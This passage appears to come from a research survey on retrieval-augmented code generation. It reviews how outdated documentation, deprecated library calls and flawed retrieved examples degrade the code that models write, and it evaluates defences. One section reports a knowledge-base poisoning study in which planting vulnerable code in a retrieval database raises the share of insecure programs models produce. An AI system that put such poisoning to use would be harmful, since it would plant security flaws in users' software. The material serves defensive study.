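| Seaborn before 0.13.0 | `sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)` |
| Seaborn 0.13.0 | `sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)` |

GPT-4o-mini wrote the older call when it had no tutorial, and the benchmark rejected it with a message that named the two new arguments. Tutorials for the older and newer versions of seaborn would both discuss violin plots and bandwidth, so a search for those words could easily return the wrong one. A project that still uses an older seaborn needs `bw`, so the newer tutorial isn't always the right choice.

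GPT-4o, working as an agent with DuckDuckGo search, solved 23.9% of the problems, less than half of what it solved with no help. The agent program may have caused much of this drop, so outdated web pages are only one possible explanation. When the agent could also run its code, it solved 33.2%.

### Following documentation for a changed library

The models in GitChameleon had probably seen the required versions before. *EVOR* (Su, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested changes that no model could have seen by altering SciPy and TensorFlow and adapting existing problems to the altered libraries. With documentation retrieved by Zhou and colleagues' method, GPT-3.5-turbo's score rose from 17.6% to 32.4% on 142 SciPy problems and from 11.1% to 33.3% on 45 TensorFlow problems. CodeLlama-34B's score rose from 11.3% to 16.9% on SciPy and from 17.8% to 37.8% on TensorFlow. Both models are now old, but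 memory of the new interfaces cannot explain their gains.

*When LLMs Lag Behind* tested 11 models on 270 real changes to Python libraries, most of which were newer than the models' training data. With only a short description of the change, 75% of the programs used the new interface at least partly, and 43% of those ran. With full documentation, 93% used it and 66% of those ran. Multiplying the rates shows that about 32% of all programs used the change and ran with the short description, and about 62% did with full documentation. These figures are upper limits on correct use, because a program that runs can still give a wrong result.

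Functions with changed names, arguments or return types were the hardest. With full documentation, 58% of the programs that used such a change ran, compared with 77% when the model had to switch to a replacement function and 64% when the function was new. For some models, adding the documentation made results on changed functions worse. GPT-4o-mini wrote 94 programs that used the change and ran when given only the short description, but 87 when also given the full documentation. Asking the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation raised the average across all three kinds of change from 66% to 74%.

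The models rarely reverted completely to the old interface. In the runs with reasoning and checking, they ignored the change in 195 of 2,970 programs, and only about 32 of those used just the old function. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) also suggests that models follow the documentation they receive. It scored programs both with deprecated calls accepted and with them rejected. The gap between the two scores was smallest, at 3.66 points, when the model had retrieved documentation.

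Newer models handle library versions better. In *LibEvoBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on every measure for PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. But a model's training cannot cover releases that came out afterwards. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) describes a benchmark that runs each program with both older and newer library versions. It includes only tasks for which GPT-5.4's unaided program failed with at least one of them. Such tasks evidently still exist, but the benchmark cannot show how common they are because it includes no others.

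### Outdated code from the same project

If models follow the documentation they receive, they may also follow outdated pages. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, tested this with 17 functions from five Python projects, including Flask and Requests. Each function had gained or lost one to three arguments in a single update. The model had to write a call to the function, and the prompt contained the current definition, the old one, both or neither. The prompt did not indicate which definition was current.

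| Definition in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, correct | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, outdated | GPT-4.1-mini, correct | GPT-4.1-mini, outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 17 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Old | 0 | 15 | 1 | 13 |

The models almost always failed without a definition, so giving them the old one hardly reduced the number of correct answers. It did change their mistakes, since most calls now matched the old version of the code, whereas calls written without a definition had matched neither version. In one case, the current `chop_cells` function in the text-formatting library Rich needed three arguments, but the model supplied the two that the old definition required.

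Across both models, 22 of the 28 outdated calls left out a new argument. Python would normally report a missing required argument when the line ran, so a coding agent that runs its program could repair most of these calls. A programmer who only reads the suggestion might not notice the error, because the call matches an earlier version of the project.

When the prompt contained both the current and the old definition, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote four outdated calls and GPT-4.1-mini wrote five, whichever definition came first. Retrieving the current definition therefore mattered more than ranking it above the old one.

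The study is small, and its tasks gave the model little information besides the definition. Weng and colleagues also checked the calls by pattern matching instead of running them, so they may have rejected some valid ones. They kept only tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could solve with the current definition, which excluded two. With those two included, the model still wrote outdated calls on 15 of 19 tasks. The effect is far too large to be due to chance, but its size in ordinary use is unknown.

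### Security flaws carried into new code

An insecure example is harder to catch by testing, because it usually runs and gives the right result. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such flaws reappear in new programs. The study used about 12,000 functions in C, C++, Java and Python, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. The model received one retrieved function as its example, and another language model judged whether the new code was vulnerable.

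These are the percentages of programs that the judge considered vulnerable when the database held only repaired functions, and when it held a flawed function for every repaired one:

| Model | Embeddings, repaired only | Embeddings, half flawed | BM25, repaired only | BM25, half flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 47 | 27 | 37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 38 | 22 | 40 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 29 | 52 | 27 | 45 |
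| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 25 | 50 | 28 | 43 |

When half the database was flawed, both search methods returned flawed code for 42% to 43% of requests, so they did little to avoid it. If the share of GPT-4o's programs judged flawed after a repaired example stayed the same, the judge must have found flaws in about three-quarters of the programs GPT-4o wrote after a flawed example from the embedding search, and in about half of those written after one from BM25.

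A database can do harm even when very little of its code is flawed. When one flawed example related to the request was included among all the repaired functions, GPT-4o's rate rose from 26% to 42% with the embedding search, but only from 27% to 30% with BM25. The embedding search returned flawed code for 38% of requests, and BM25 for 5%. The two methods returned flawed code equally often when half the database was flawed, so this isn't good evidence that keyword search is safer.

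The design probably overstates how often flaws carry over from examples that are merely similar. The database apparently included the repaired version of the function the model had to write. GPT-4o's programs had a similarity score to that version of 0.75 when the embedding search was used and 0.18 when BM25 was used, so the model was probably copying much of what it received. The flawed version of a function would be just as easy to copy.

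The judge was also right only 77% to 81% of the time. It could have labeled about a fifth of the programs vulnerable even if all of them had been safe, so the rates for the repaired database are unreliable. The increases are more informative because the same judge assessed both conditions.

*SoK* (2025), by contrast, found that models shown one vulnerable example did not reproduce flaws more often than models shown repaired code. The tests used different tasks, so the disagreement could come from how closely the examples matched the requested code. Until someone runs both tests on the same current models, it is safer to assume that flaws can carry over, especially from an example that nearly answers the request.

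### Whether search methods rank good code higher

Geng and colleagues tested the search step separately, with 42,725 queries and 134,907 pieces of code in 11 languages. They paired good code with a flawed alternative and counted how often each of 23 search methods gave the good code the higher score. Choosing at random would give 50%. These are the results on four of their seven datasets:

| Search method | Fixed over buggy Java code | Secure over vulnerable code, SafeCoder | Secure over vulnerable code, CVEFixes | Current over deprecated functions |
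|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 64.9 | 51.1 | 56.8 | 17.7 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 62.6 | 47.6 | 64.5 | 53.4 |
| RepLLaMA-8B | 65.5 | 50.9 | 63.2 | 54.2 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 68.2 | 57.5 | 69.6 | 57.3 |

Voyage-code-3, a commercial embedding model, performed best overall but scored the deprecated version equal to or higher than the current one in more than 40% of pairs. OpenAI's model was good at finding relevant code on SafeCoder (nDCG@10 of 77.5) but slightly worse than chance at ranking the secure version above the vulnerable one. A high relevance score therefore doesn't show that a search method avoids insecure code.

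BM25's 17.7% probably comes mostly from ties, which the measure counts as failures, rather than from a strong preference for deprecated functions. The queries never name the function, and the two versions in many pairs differ only in the function they call, so BM25 often has no basis for scoring them differently. Its average ranks for the current and deprecated code were also nearly equal.

Some embedding models accept an instruction along with the query. Geng and colleagues compared instructions asking for safer or updated code with instructions asking for vulnerable or outdated code, and the scores hardly changed.

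The researchers got better results by training two versions of RepLLaMA, an open embedding model, on pairs of good and flawed code. They report improvements of 20% to 30% in how often the good code ranked higher, with little effect on relevance. When three older code models received examples from the retrained search, they wrote fewer vulnerable programs and used fewer deprecated functions. The researchers measured security by checking 575 programs with CodeQL, which scans code for known kinds of flaw.

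The result for deprecated functions may not extend to future library releases. The training data used the same 145 pairs of old and new functions as the benchmark, so the search model may have learned which of those functions were obsolete. It would need new training pairs when a library deprecated other functions.

### Removing, labelling and testing examples

Tests by Weng and colleagues give a rough idea of what removing old code could achieve. The two models wrote four and five outdated calls in 17 tasks when given both the old and current definitions, and none when given only the current one. Adding the current definition to a prompt that had only the old one prevented more outdated calls, 11 and eight, so a team with limited time would do better to add the documentation for a new release before removing the old pages. The researchers chose the definitions by hand, so the results don't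 show how well an automatic clean-up would work.

If some projects still need old pages, it is better to label every chunk with its version and search only the chunks that fit the project than to delete those pages. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes a system that reads the version from a file's name or header, or has a language model find it in the text. The system stores the label with the chunk's embedding and uses it as a filter. On a collection of software documents, the two ways of finding the version gave results within three points of each other, so reading the name or header is enough when the files are clearly labelled. The test covered only retrieving information from documents, so the filter's effect on generated code still needs measuring.

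Weng and colleagues recommend, but did not test, showing the model the date or project revision of each retrieved snippet and rebuilding the search index when the project changes. In their earlier pilot runs, strong models tended to ignore misleading snippets when the task named the intended function or version, which is some reason to expect labels to help. But the GitChameleon prompts always named the version, and the models without documentation still failed about half the problems or more. Labels can help a model choose between pages only if the database contains documentation for the right version.

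Su and colleagues ran programs before storing them as examples. Their system, EvoR, executes each program the model writes and adds it to the database if it finishes without an error. If the program fails, the system stores it together with the error message. Later tasks can retrieve both kinds of entry. These are the average percentages of problems solved on the two altered libraries and two little-used programming languages:

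| What changed between attempts | GPT-3.5-turbo | CodeLlama-34B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.4 | 20.4 |
| The database grew | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| The model rewrote the search query | 28.4 | 23.9 |
| Both | 35.3 | 32.2 |

The growing database added only one or two points by itself, but about seven or eight when the model also rewrote its queries. Su and colleagues did not compare it with a database of the same programs unlabelled and untested, so the gain may come from having more examples rather than from checking them.

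Running an example is still worthwhile if the test uses the library version the project needs. A tutorial that worked in 2023 can fail with a later release, so a team would have to rerun its examples after each update. These tests would catch removed functions and missing arguments, but they could miss a deprecated function that still works and would pass a program that creates insecure 1,024-bit keys.

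Scanning could catch some of those insecure examples, but Geng and colleagues did not test it on the database. They warn that scanners raise many false alarms. Suppose 5% of a collection is flawed and a scanner classifies 80% of both flawed and sound examples correctly, about the accuracy of the judge used by Lin and colleagues. In 100 examples, it would flag four of the five flawed ones and 19 of the 95 sound ones. Deleting everything it flagged would remove a fifth of the sound examples, so people would have to review the flagged ones.

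Another defence leaves the database as it is and adds security advice to the prompt. *RESCUE* (2025) retrieves past vulnerabilities with their repairs, such as replacing `yaml.load()`, which can be unsafe on untrusted files, with `yaml.safe_load()`. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025) tested CodeGuarder, a system that splits a request into smaller tasks and retrieves security advice for each. It improved the security rate of the generated code by an average of 20% with ordinary databases, and by 32% and 22% with two kinds of flawed database. *SEEK* (2026) points out that both systems retrieve advice by similarity and treat the entries as largely separate, so they can miss a relevant warning.
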